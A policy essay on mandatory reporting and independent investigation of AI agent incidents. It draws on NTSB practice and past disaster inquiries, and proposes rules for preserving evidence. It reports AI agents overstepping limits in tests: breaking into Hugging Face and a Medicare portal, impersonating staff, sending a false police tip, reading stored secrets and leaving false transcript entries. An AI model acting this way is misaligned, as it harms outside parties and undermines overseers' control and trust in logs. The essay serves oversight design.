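Three federal agencies published a much better definition the next day, in guidance that companies are free to ignore. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers any case in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The July breach easily qualifies under this definition, and the unauthorised internet access in May probably does too.

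### When the people affected find out

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted part of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on 10 September. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials did not believe it had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

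Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government then took about two weeks to tell the public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and text messages to describe delays and worries in Canberra. As in the Valencia flood, news of the danger had to pass through more than one organisation, and each could delay it.

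Delays like this can happen because a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, or because it doesn't know what its agents have done. Deadlines that run from discovery address only the first cause. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before the company knew about the tip, so even New York's 72-hour limit would have barely shortened it.

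Reporting therefore depends partly on detection. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to tell which developer's agent was responsible for an action. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the attack ended, and better attribution could have shortened that delay. Without it, a company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report than a careful competitor.

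### Two reports that nobody required

Some organisations report incidents without being legally required to. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They also tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff. Nobody was harmed, but the agents twice found their way back to the real site after Trajectory redirected them to a copy.

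Both organisations published accounts on 13 November. Trajectory admitted that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Its account therefore covered a failure by people as well as by models, unlike the investigation METR was allowed to carry out at OpenAI. Epoch proposed that testers should get consent beforehand, monitor agents during a test and report fully afterwards.

Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish, and compares such reports to the private ship inspections that came before government regulation. This explanation is plausible, but it implies a limit to voluntary reporting. Epoch knew about the incident and could write about it. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside a company, or the victim never notices, no one else will publish an account, so the company lacks this reason to be candid. Neely concedes that two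 reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

The case also shows a gap in the state laws, which require frontier developers, but not firms that test or use their models, to report incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens to it afterwards.

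### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI's brief of September 2026 recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. It points out that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and AI firms' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its other proposals include independent investigations of serious cases, duties to preserve data, and trials of a safe harbour, a legal promise to reduce or remove penalties for those who report promptly and candidly.

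The Hugging Face case strongly supports the wider scope. OpenAI's staff saw all three early signs during internal training or testing, before any known harm to Hugging Face's own systems. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of the 27 June alert, an outside authority would have heard about it by 30 June, eleven days before agents began breaking into those systems. Under a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. A short deadline is therefore much more useful when the law covers near misses.

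OpenAI now wants part of this change. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But it proposed to cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the agents' use of a message board inside OpenAI, which was the warning sign most worth acting on.

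The main objection to a wider reporting duty is that it would give investigators too many trivial reports. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for concentrating on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The concern is reasonable, because counting each agent in the July attack separately would have produced about 700 reports of the same failure, and officials who receive thousands of reports may miss the important one.

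But this is mainly an argument against investigating everything, and a government can collect many short reports while investigating few of them. In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency for significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. California's form already collects only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

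A workable triage rule could have five parts:

1. A developer or tester files a short report within 72 hours if an AI agent, without instruction, gets past a limit on its access or monitoring, or acts on someone else's system. No harm is necessary, and training, testing and internal use all count.
2. Events with the same cause go into one report, which the company updates.
3. The company immediately tells anyone whose system the agent touched.
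4. The authority opens a full investigation if an agent broke into an outside system or caused serious harm, or if the same problem returns after the company knew about it.
5. The authority also investigates a small random sample of the remaining reports, to check that companies describe incidents accurately.

Under this rule, Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip would each have required a short report and prompt notice, but probably not a full investigation. The Medicare breach would have required a full investigation. A single report would have covered all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

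The rule would also have caught the Hugging Face problem early. Staff saw unauthorised internet access around 26 May, which would have led to a short report by the end of the month. When the message board and a route through the network turned up again on 27 June, the repetition would have triggered a full investigation before anyone outside OpenAI knew there was a problem.

Companies could still avoid reporting incidents by not looking closely at what their agents do. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law already gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and a wider duty to report could strengthen that incentive. Random checks would help only a little, because they cover only reported incidents. A safe harbour might help more. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the US task force discussed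 a similar idea on 12 November for operators of critical infrastructure, who may fear legal consequences if they describe attacks in detail.

An early report also does not by itself stop a dangerous test. The reporting provisions in California and New York let officials receive and review reports but not order a company to halt its agents, so on 27 June that decision would still have been OpenAI's.

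## Who appoints and controls the investigators

At present, when an authority learns of an AI incident, the company involved usually chooses who investigates it. AI companies also decide what, when and how to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

Governments and companies call almost every inquiry independent, so the word alone tells readers little. Five narrower questions are easier to check:

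1. Appointment: who chose the investigators, and could the findings hurt that person?
2. Terms of reference: who set the questions, and can the investigators add to them?
3. Money: who pays, and could the payer stop the work by cutting off the funds?
4. Published text: who can cut, soften or delay what the investigators write?
5. Dismissal: who can remove the investigators before they report?

An inquiry can do well on one part and badly on another. METR, for instance, took no fee from OpenAI but worked within the questions and dates that OpenAI set. Doing well on all five parts doesn't make investigators competent or get them evidence. Getting evidence depends more on their legal power to compel it.

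### The test applied to three disasters

The inquiries into the 1987 storm in England, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the 2021 flood in Zhengzhou, China, had very different relationships with the people they investigated.

| Part | Outside assessors, 1987 storm | House committee, Katrina | State Council team, Zhengzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The defence secretary, who was responsible for the Met Office | The Republican Speaker of the House; Democratic leaders put nobody forward | China's central government |
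| Terms of reference | The defence secretary | A resolution of the House | The central government |
| Money | Public funds; both assessors had senior posts elsewhere | Congress | The central government |
| Published text | The assessors signed their own conclusions | The committee's members | The central government released it |
| Dismissal | No legal protection | The White House could not remove members | No legal protection |

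After the 1987 storm, the Met Office reviewed its own performance. The defence secretary, George Younger, whose ministry included the Met Office at the time, asked two outsiders to assess the review: Sir Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, a mathematician who headed the body that funded British universities, and Robert Pearce, a professor of meteorology at Reading.

This arrangement was weak on paper, because the minister answerable for the Met Office chose its assessors. But the main questions were technical, and two scientists with reputations of their own could judge whether the Met Office's explanation was sound. The reviews led to more observations from the ocean south and west of Britain, better computer models and changes to forecasters' training. The assessors were less well placed to ask whether the government had given the Met Office enough money, since the minister who appointed them was part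 of that government. Two scientists reviewing a forecasting service were also unlikely to look closely at the rest of the warning chain, such as what broadcasters and emergency services did with the information they had.

Three reports on Hurricane Katrina were published in about nine months. One came from a House committee whose eleven members were all Republicans. Democratic leaders wanted an outside commission like the one on the 11 September attacks, and doubted that Republicans would properly investigate a Republican administration. A few Democrats, mostly from the Gulf states, took part in the hearings anyway.

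The committee was much tougher than its critics expected. Its report, *A Failure of Initiative*, blamed every level of government and found that the White House had discounted damage reports that proved accurate. It credited the weather forecasts with saving lives and concluded that incomplete evacuation had led to preventable deaths. The committee learned less about the president's own role, partly because the White House withheld papers. Because of the boycott, hardly any Democrats contributed to the findings, and their leaders could go on demanding a commission as if the committee had settled nothing.

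The Senate gave the job to its existing homeland security committee, which had members and staff from both parties. The committee held 22 hearings and recommended abolishing FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and creating a new one. Its senior Democrat, Joe Lieberman, supported the joint report and added separate criticism of the White House.

President Bush's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, wrote the third report, which made 125 recommendations. She had the easiest access to the records that Congress was struggling to get, but she worked for the president, whose decisions those records might call into question. She wrote at length about how federal departments should coordinate, but little about whether the president had acted well.

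Hoefer argues that governments will deal with AI harms more easily if everyone works from a shared factual record. But with only one record, readers have no other account to check it against. Although the three teams that investigated Katrina duplicated a lot of work, a reader who suspected the White House of going easy on itself could compare its account with two others.

On 20 July 2021, extreme rain flooded Zhengzhou, including a metro line on which 14 people died. The State Council, China's central government, sent a team that could compel any local official to provide documents and testimony. Few inquiries in democracies have comparable power over the people they question.

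The team used that power to establish facts that city officials had tried to hide. Officials had concealed or held back from the count 139 of the 380 people dead or missing in Zhengzhou. The team also found that the city raised its emergency response to the top level only after the weather service had issued its fifth red warning, the most serious kind. The authorities disciplined 89 officials and demoted the city's Communist Party secretary.

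The report mainly criticized the city government and the levels below it. It didn't examine how the central government had supervised Zhengzhou, or the restrictions on mourning and reporting that followed the flood. An official could therefore learn from it that hiding deaths from Beijing is dangerous, but not whether a freer press would have exposed the deaths sooner. Its factual findings deserve considerable weight because they embarrassed powerful local people. But the lack of criticism of the central government is almost no evidence that it acted well, since the team wasn't free to fault it.

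### How the NTSB protects its independence

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, then separated the two in 1974 on the grounds that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The NTSB explains that an accident may expose the department's own failings, because the department regulates transport.

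A recent accident shows why investigators' independence matters. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk, and in March it issued urgent recommendations, which the transport secretary acted on immediately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages that airspace, is part of the transport department. If the NTSB had still been part of the department too, its investigators would have been criticising colleagues under the same boss.

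The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The Senate confirms the chair separately. No more than three members may belong to one party, and at least three must have relevant technical qualifications. The law defines what the board investigates, so no minister writes terms of reference after a crash.

Congress funds the board. When the board sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, which makes it harder for a president to cut the request without Congress knowing. Board members vote on major reports in public and can write dissents. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturer can edit the reports.

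Protection from dismissal has turned out to be the weakest of the board's safeguards. The law lets a president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who sued, arguing that there had been no such cause. A fixed term gives an investigator little protection if a president can end it early and the courts rule on the dismissal only later. Presidents can also leave seats empty, and the board's annual report for 2025 shows one of the five vacant.

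### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB is independent of the aviation industry, but under its party system it invites organisations whose people or products were involved in an accident to supply technical experts. After an airliner crash, these organisations usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right.

An NTSB employee leads the investigation and divides it into groups, such as engines, structures and flight recorders. Each group has an NTSB leader and specialists from the parties. An engineer from the manufacturer may need only minutes to identify a broken part and the drawings that describe it, while an outsider would need days.

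The rules limit what the parties get in return. They can't send lawyers or insurers' employees. They help to collect and check the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them. Each party may submit its own view of what happened, which the NTSB publishes. The NTSB can remove a party that leaks information or promotes its own version of events during the investigation. It removed Tesla in 2018 for releasing information about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after Boeing discussed the lost door panel with reporters.

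The best-known dispute over the system concerns TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited. Much of their work was on how hot the air-conditioning units beneath the tank could make it, and in 1997 they flew a 747 fitted with sensors to measure the heat.

In 1980, Boeing had done a study for the US Air Force on overheating fuel in the centre tank of the 747's military version. It did not give the study to the NTSB until 1999, almost three years after the crash. Boeing said that the study came from its military business and that the commercial staff working with investigators hadn't known about it.

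That explanation may be true, and the NTSB reached its conclusion about the tank anyway, but it is not very reassuring. A manufacturer can mislead an investigation without anyone lying if the engineers it sends don't know what another division has in its files. Likewise, an investigator who had relied only on the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage would have received a sincere but badly incomplete account.

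In 1999 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned that parties facing huge damages claims had strong reasons to steer the NTSB's findings. They recommended that the board draw more on experts from universities and government laboratories. This is a better remedy than excluding manufacturers, because it gives investigators other experts to consult.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something like an NTSB for computer security. President Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021. It had about fifteen members, some from federal agencies and others from technology and security companies. A senior Department of Homeland Security (DHS) official chaired it, and a Google executive was deputy chair. All the members had other jobs, and the board had no power to compel evidence.

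Biden ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that reached several federal agencies through corrupted software updates. Its first review instead covered Log4j, a flaw in widely used open-source software. The choice may have been sensible, but it showed that the board did not fully control its agenda.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs examined the board's weaknesses in a January 2024 hearing, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who ran a security company, told senators that an NTSB built like the board would have the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive investigating crashes. Wheeler wanted full-time investigators in an independent civilian agency.

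Wheeler also opposed giving compulsory powers to the board as it stood. Companies could use them against competitors, and officials could use them to regulate indirectly. But an independent board should have them. Compulsory powers increase the harm an investigator with a conflict of interest can do, so lawmakers should settle who sits on a board before deciding what it can demand.

John Miller, of a trade group representing 80 technology companies, testified that some of its members valued the knowledge that security firms bring, while others feared that a few companies would gain influence over their rivals. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, was more willing to grant compulsory powers. According to The Washington Times (2024), he argued that a subpoena can be "a basic and useful mechanism" when a company has profits to protect.

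Three months later the board published its best work, a review of how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key, then realised that it had no evidence for that explanation. It corrected the post months later, after repeated questions from the board. The review showed that part-time members without compulsory powers could produce a harsh and useful report, but they did so with Microsoft's cooperation, which nobody could have compelled.

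After the change of president in January 2025, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board never finished its examination of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies.

The law that DHS had proposed two years earlier might not have saved the board. The draft (DHS, 2023) would have given the board a basis in statute, but the homeland security secretary would have designated the chair, and either the president or the secretary could have told the board when to meet. Two politicians would therefore still have controlled much of its work.

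### Proposals for an AI investigation body

Calls for a new agency grew after the Hugging Face breach. In September, experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) asked for a federal investigative body, and one warned that "luck is no substitute for the law". Later that month, GovAI described the investigations so far as limited and voluntary.

The proposal closest to the NTSB is a Democratic bill from Senator Ed Markey, described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint five board members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign fault or legal liability.

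Markey's board would investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. It could probably investigate the Hugging Face case, even though Hugging Face is a private company, because US policy counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. A reluctant developer might contest that, and wording that covered any outside system would avoid the argument. Five-year terms would not be enough to protect the board's members, since Brown had one too, so the bill would also need firm limits on dismissal.

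Other proposals would leave investigators closer to the government's own AI programmes. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would put an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with members chosen by the heads of agencies. NIST helped to write October's voluntary guidance on AI incidents. If a company had an incident despite following that guidance, the board would have to judge advice that its own parent agency helped to write. Congress moved the NTSB out of the transport department to avoid this problem.

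The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents to the commerce secretary. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the secretary could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. A regulator needs such powers, but engineers will be more guarded with an investigator whose department can fine their employer. The bill partly addresses this by preventing materials that a company created only for a report from being used in cases against it.

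The bipartisan bill of November would combine a cyber and AI review board with safeguards for the government's own AI agents and stronger coordination between technology providers and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, DiMolfetta reported. Support from both parties would help such a board outlast an election, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's history suggests that the first things to check are who can dismiss the new board's members and who chooses its cases.

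Congress could also investigate by itself. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies from January, while Republicans complained that regulators weren't using the laws they had. It also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favoured existing law and told the committee that the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. That is a good argument for giving any investigator the right to question staff, whatever one thinks of new regulation.

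A congressional investigation could begin quickly and use compulsory powers, but one party may refuse to take part, as happened after Katrina. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission with public and private members, citing the 11 September commission as a precedent. It would define the government's role in AI rather than investigate why a particular agent escaped control. A temporary commission's experience would also be lost when it closed.

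### Whether only developers have the expertise

Any outside board would face the largely valid objection that the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it. OpenAI's staff know how they trained the model behind most of the July attack, and much of that knowledge is secret. Herr similarly told senators that a cybersecurity board whose members had no potential conflicts of interest would be too disconnected from the systems it investigated to do meaningful work. Herr proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside.

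But the Hugging Face investigation suggests that lack of access limits outside investigators more than lack of ability does. Once METR's team had enough transcripts, it explained the agents' motives better than OpenAI did. The team still needed explanations from OpenAI's researchers, which is the kind of help a party system is designed to provide.

An AI version in July might have had a federal investigator lead the case, with separate groups for the agents' behaviour, the test environment, the training and the staff's response to the alerts. OpenAI and Hugging Face would both have supplied engineers, but neither would have been allowed to send lawyers, write the analysis or set the dates. OpenAI could have argued publicly that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and the investigators could have explained why they disagreed.

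The system would work less well for AI than for aviation if investigators lacked their own engineers and computing power. After a crash, the NTSB can take control of the wreckage and read the flight recorders in its own laboratory. Its staff completed 529 readouts of recorders and other devices in 2025, along with 210 reports on materials. An investigator of AI incidents without comparable resources would depend on the developer for the models, the computers to run them and the transcripts, and the developer's experts would end up doing the investigation.

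Aviation investigations also benefit from disagreement among the parties. An engine maker has an incentive to point out a fault in the airframe, and a pilots' union will challenge an airline that blames the crew. Hugging Face could have provided some of that disagreement in July. But when agents misbehave entirely inside one company, as they did in May and June, the developer may be the only party. The engineers who answered the June alert had no union to present their side, so an investigator would have heard it mainly through their employer. A board could partly make up for this by inviting specialists from universities or research groups such as METR, and by interviewing employees without their managers present.

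## Getting and preserving the records

However independent its members are, an investigation can use only evidence that still exists and that it can obtain. Someone has to create a record, keep it, hand it over and show that nobody has altered it. Someone then has to publish enough of it for readers to judge the conclusions. At Altenahr the first step failed because the flood destroyed the gauge. More often the evidence exists, but people later lose, withhold or change it.

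### Missing evidence in three flood inquiries

The House committee on Hurricane Katrina wanted the emails of President Bush's senior staff, which could have shown what the White House knew as New Orleans flooded. The White House handed over thousands of pages but withheld the emails, arguing that advisers would be less frank if Congress could read their advice. That is a fair reason to protect advice about what to do, but a weak one for messages about which levees had broken. The committee could issue subpoenas, and it subpoenaed the Pentagon in December 2005. Its chairman, Tom Davis, chose not to subpoena the White House and accepted a briefing instead.

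The parliamentary committee investigating the Ahr valley flood did not get the state police's helicopter footage until September 2022, about a year into its work. The crew had filmed the flooded villages shortly after ten in the evening on 14 July 2021, when people were signalling with lights from their houses. Roger Lewentz, the interior minister responsible for the police, had maintained that he had no clear picture of a disaster that night. He said he had not known about the videos, and resigned in October 2022.

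More legal power would have done little for the Ahr committee, because it could already demand files but didn't know the videos existed. An early preservation order would have helped more if it had named the likely kinds of record, such as aircraft video, radio traffic and phone messages, and required every agency to list what it held. Such an order works whether an agency is hiding a record or has forgotten it.

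Neither a preservation order nor a subpoena would have been enough in Genoa, where the Fereggiano stream overflowed on 4 November 2011 and six people died. City officials then produced an account with false timings, which made the flood look too sudden for anyone to have reacted. Italian courts convicted officials over the falsification. With a preservation order and a subpoena, investigators would still have obtained the false account. To expose a forgery, they need records that the forger doesn't control, such as residents' videos or another agency's recordings of emergency calls.

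Compulsory powers help when someone refuses to hand over a document known to exist. A preservation order helps when nobody has worked out what records exist, and independent copies help when the holder may have changed the record. AI investigators should expect to need all three, because one company often holds nearly all the records.

### What an AI investigator needs

METR published a proposal for investigating AI incidents on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their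 users' intentions.

Under the proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part in the misbehaviour, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause in training, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts first, after a narrower investigation.

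METR says that to answer such questions, researchers need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations it also recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and repeat some of the training to see how much that data influenced the behaviour. These tests would be expensive for a large model, but they could separate a real cause from a coincidence.

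Ezell and colleagues worked through the same problem a year earlier and paid more attention to the records. They match each kind of record to the explanations it can test. A log of changes to the system can show a design fault, while the web pages an agent read can show a malicious instruction. The agent's written reasoning and its actions are relevant to every kind of cause in their scheme. They also want logs from the software around the model, including its filters, because a fault there can look like a bad decision by the model.

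| Record | What it can show | METR's proposal | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with timestamps | What the agent did, in what order, and the reasons it wrote down | Complete transcripts | Complete logs, including those of filters and other components |
| Model weights or a frozen copy | Whether the behaviour happens again, and under what conditions | Ability to run every model involved | Access to the same version when an incident is severe enough |
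| Prompts and settings | What the agent was told to do and which tools it had | Test environments, to reconstruct the incident | Prompts, software versions, random seeds and the state of each tool |
| Monitoring alerts and staff responses | When people could have stopped the agent and what they decided | Which safeguards were active | Outputs of automatic filters |
| Training data | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Searches of the data, and ideally ablation tests | Descriptions of the data and methods, with a log of changes |
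| Staff interviews | Reasons and doubts that nobody wrote down | Included | Not listed |

Both lists cover the model much better than the people running it. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator would want the alert of 27 June, the messages the on-call staff exchanged about it, their reasons for letting the test continue, and what they passed on to the next team. METR's interviews could recover some of this, though people remember conversations poorly after several weeks. A list of records to preserve should therefore include chat messages, incident tickets and handover notes. Without these records, investigators could explain the agents' behaviour in detail and still not know why nobody stopped the agents.

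Both documents are also only recommendations, so companies don't have to follow them. GovAI wants reporting rules to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The requirements would then be set before an incident, when a company doesn't yet know which records will embarrass it.

The frozen copy of the model is especially important because developers replace models often and a transcript can't settle why a model did something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post about "model forensics", warns against treating a harmful action as proof of a harmful aim. It reports that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. To tell a harmful aim from a benign explanation, they need to rerun the same model, changing one condition at a time.

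OpenAI encrypted the main model after the Hugging Face breach, which probably made it safer but also ruled out such experiments. A preservation rule should require a copy that investigators can run, along with the software and settings it needs.

### How companies lose evidence they have

Routine deletion is the simplest way to lose a transcript. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. They suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it when an investigation is needed. They also suggest longer periods for agents doing riskier work, such as handling money or using someone's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem.

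Keeping records for thirty days would be far too short for the recent incidents. If OpenAI had applied that limit to its internal tests, the records of what staff saw around 26 May would have been deleted on about 25 June, two days before the monitoring alert. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A year would be a more sensible minimum for agents that can reach outside systems or that run without their usual safeguards.

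Keeping everything creates the problem the Ahr committee faced, on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

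Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, although Anthropic relied on its own model to review evidence about its models. The company found the missing set while preparing material for an outside investigator, which shows a practical benefit of involving one. Developers should keep an index of which tests ran, where, and whether they had internet access, so that nobody has to work this out again from the transcripts.

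Repairs can also destroy evidence, as OpenAI's rebuild of its internal service in July may have done. Engineers are right to fix a live security problem fast, but copying the affected system first usually takes some time, so companies should practise this before an incident.

AI agents can also alter their own records, so companies must keep the logs where agents cannot reach them, and a separate folder on the same network isn't enough. Axios reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own infrastructure on 19 July, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. There is no public evidence that they used those credentials to change a log, but an investigator could not assume that they hadn't.

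In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. In practice, the record of each action should go straight to storage where anyone can add entries only by appending them, and no one can edit old ones. A separate team should control that storage, using credentials that no agent can obtain.

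Independent copies matter because storage of this kind still leaves the company in charge of the record. METR could use Hugging Face's logs to check when the attack ended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a fuller record of an incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute could publish its account on 4 August without waiting for Anthropic, whose assessment followed in October.

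When an agent runs entirely within the company that developed it, no outsider has a copy of its logs. The company could, however, send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it stops matching if anyone changes them. It reveals nothing about their contents, so it raises few objections about secrecy. Fingerprints would expose later changes but not entries that were false when written, as in some of the July transcripts. Detecting those entries requires the system that carries out the agent's commands to keep its own record of the commands.

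### The attorneys general's demands

On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve evidence about the breach. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* notes that they came from Republican-led states. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), lists eleven categories of material. They include:

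- the breach itself, and how OpenAI discovered it;
- the unreleased model, and earlier tests of the same kind;
- previous intrusions by OpenAI's models, and notes that agents left for later versions of themselves;
- internal reviews and public statements about the breach;
- safety procedures, and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards;
- the employees who were involved or knew about any of this.

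The list covers what employees knew and whether anyone had complained, unlike the seven questions that METR's team could investigate. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activities. They were right to, because an engineer who warned a manager in May might be the only person who can explain what happened to the warning.

The letter was a request, but it warned of "spoliation sanctions", the penalties a court can impose on someone who destroys or alters evidence relevant to a lawsuit. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

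The letter came thirteen days after OpenAI announced its role, and almost a month after the rebuild of the internal service. It asks for "all materials relating in any way" to each subject. Such broad wording makes it hard for a company to claim later that something fell outside the request, but gives engineers little idea of what to save first. A better letter would also have named the transcripts, the model weights, the test settings and the alert records, and asked OpenAI to suspend automatic deletion that day.

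Alabama went further three weeks later. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. Steve Marshall, the attorney general, is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and similar consumer protection laws by failing to ensure that its products were safe.

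A subpoena could produce documents that OpenAI was never going to volunteer, and preserve them for later inquiries. But consumer law is poorly suited to finding out why an internal test went wrong. Alabama is preparing a possible case against OpenAI and accused it of a "complete lack of oversight" in its announcement, so the company's lawyers and employees will answer carefully. Alabama could also settle without publishing what it learned.

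### Trade secrets, security and privacy

AI companies have good reasons to limit access to these records, because how a company trains its models may be its most valuable secret. OpenAI cut such details from METR's report on the breach. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators work on the developer's premises, or through a restricted connection, so that the developer can keep sensitive material protected.

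In aviation investigations, American law protects trade secrets that companies give to the NTSB, but the board can disclose them when public health or safety requires it, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. The company can therefore argue about publication without deciding what investigators see. AI companies should likewise be able to cite commercial secrecy as a reason to restrict publication, but not to keep evidence from a trustworthy investigator.

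Security is a harder objection. Anyone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without safeguards, and transcripts of an attack may contain methods that others could copy. Each copy held outside the company gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show why a company might hesitate to send its weights to a small research group.

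Investigators can, however, leave the weights at the company, design experiments and watch them run on an isolated machine there. But the company then controls the investigators' visits and computers, as OpenAI did during METR's six days there. An investigator with compulsory powers could reduce that control by setting the length of the visits and choosing the experiments. For the most serious cases, a secure government laboratory would be better, if it had the equipment to run such models.

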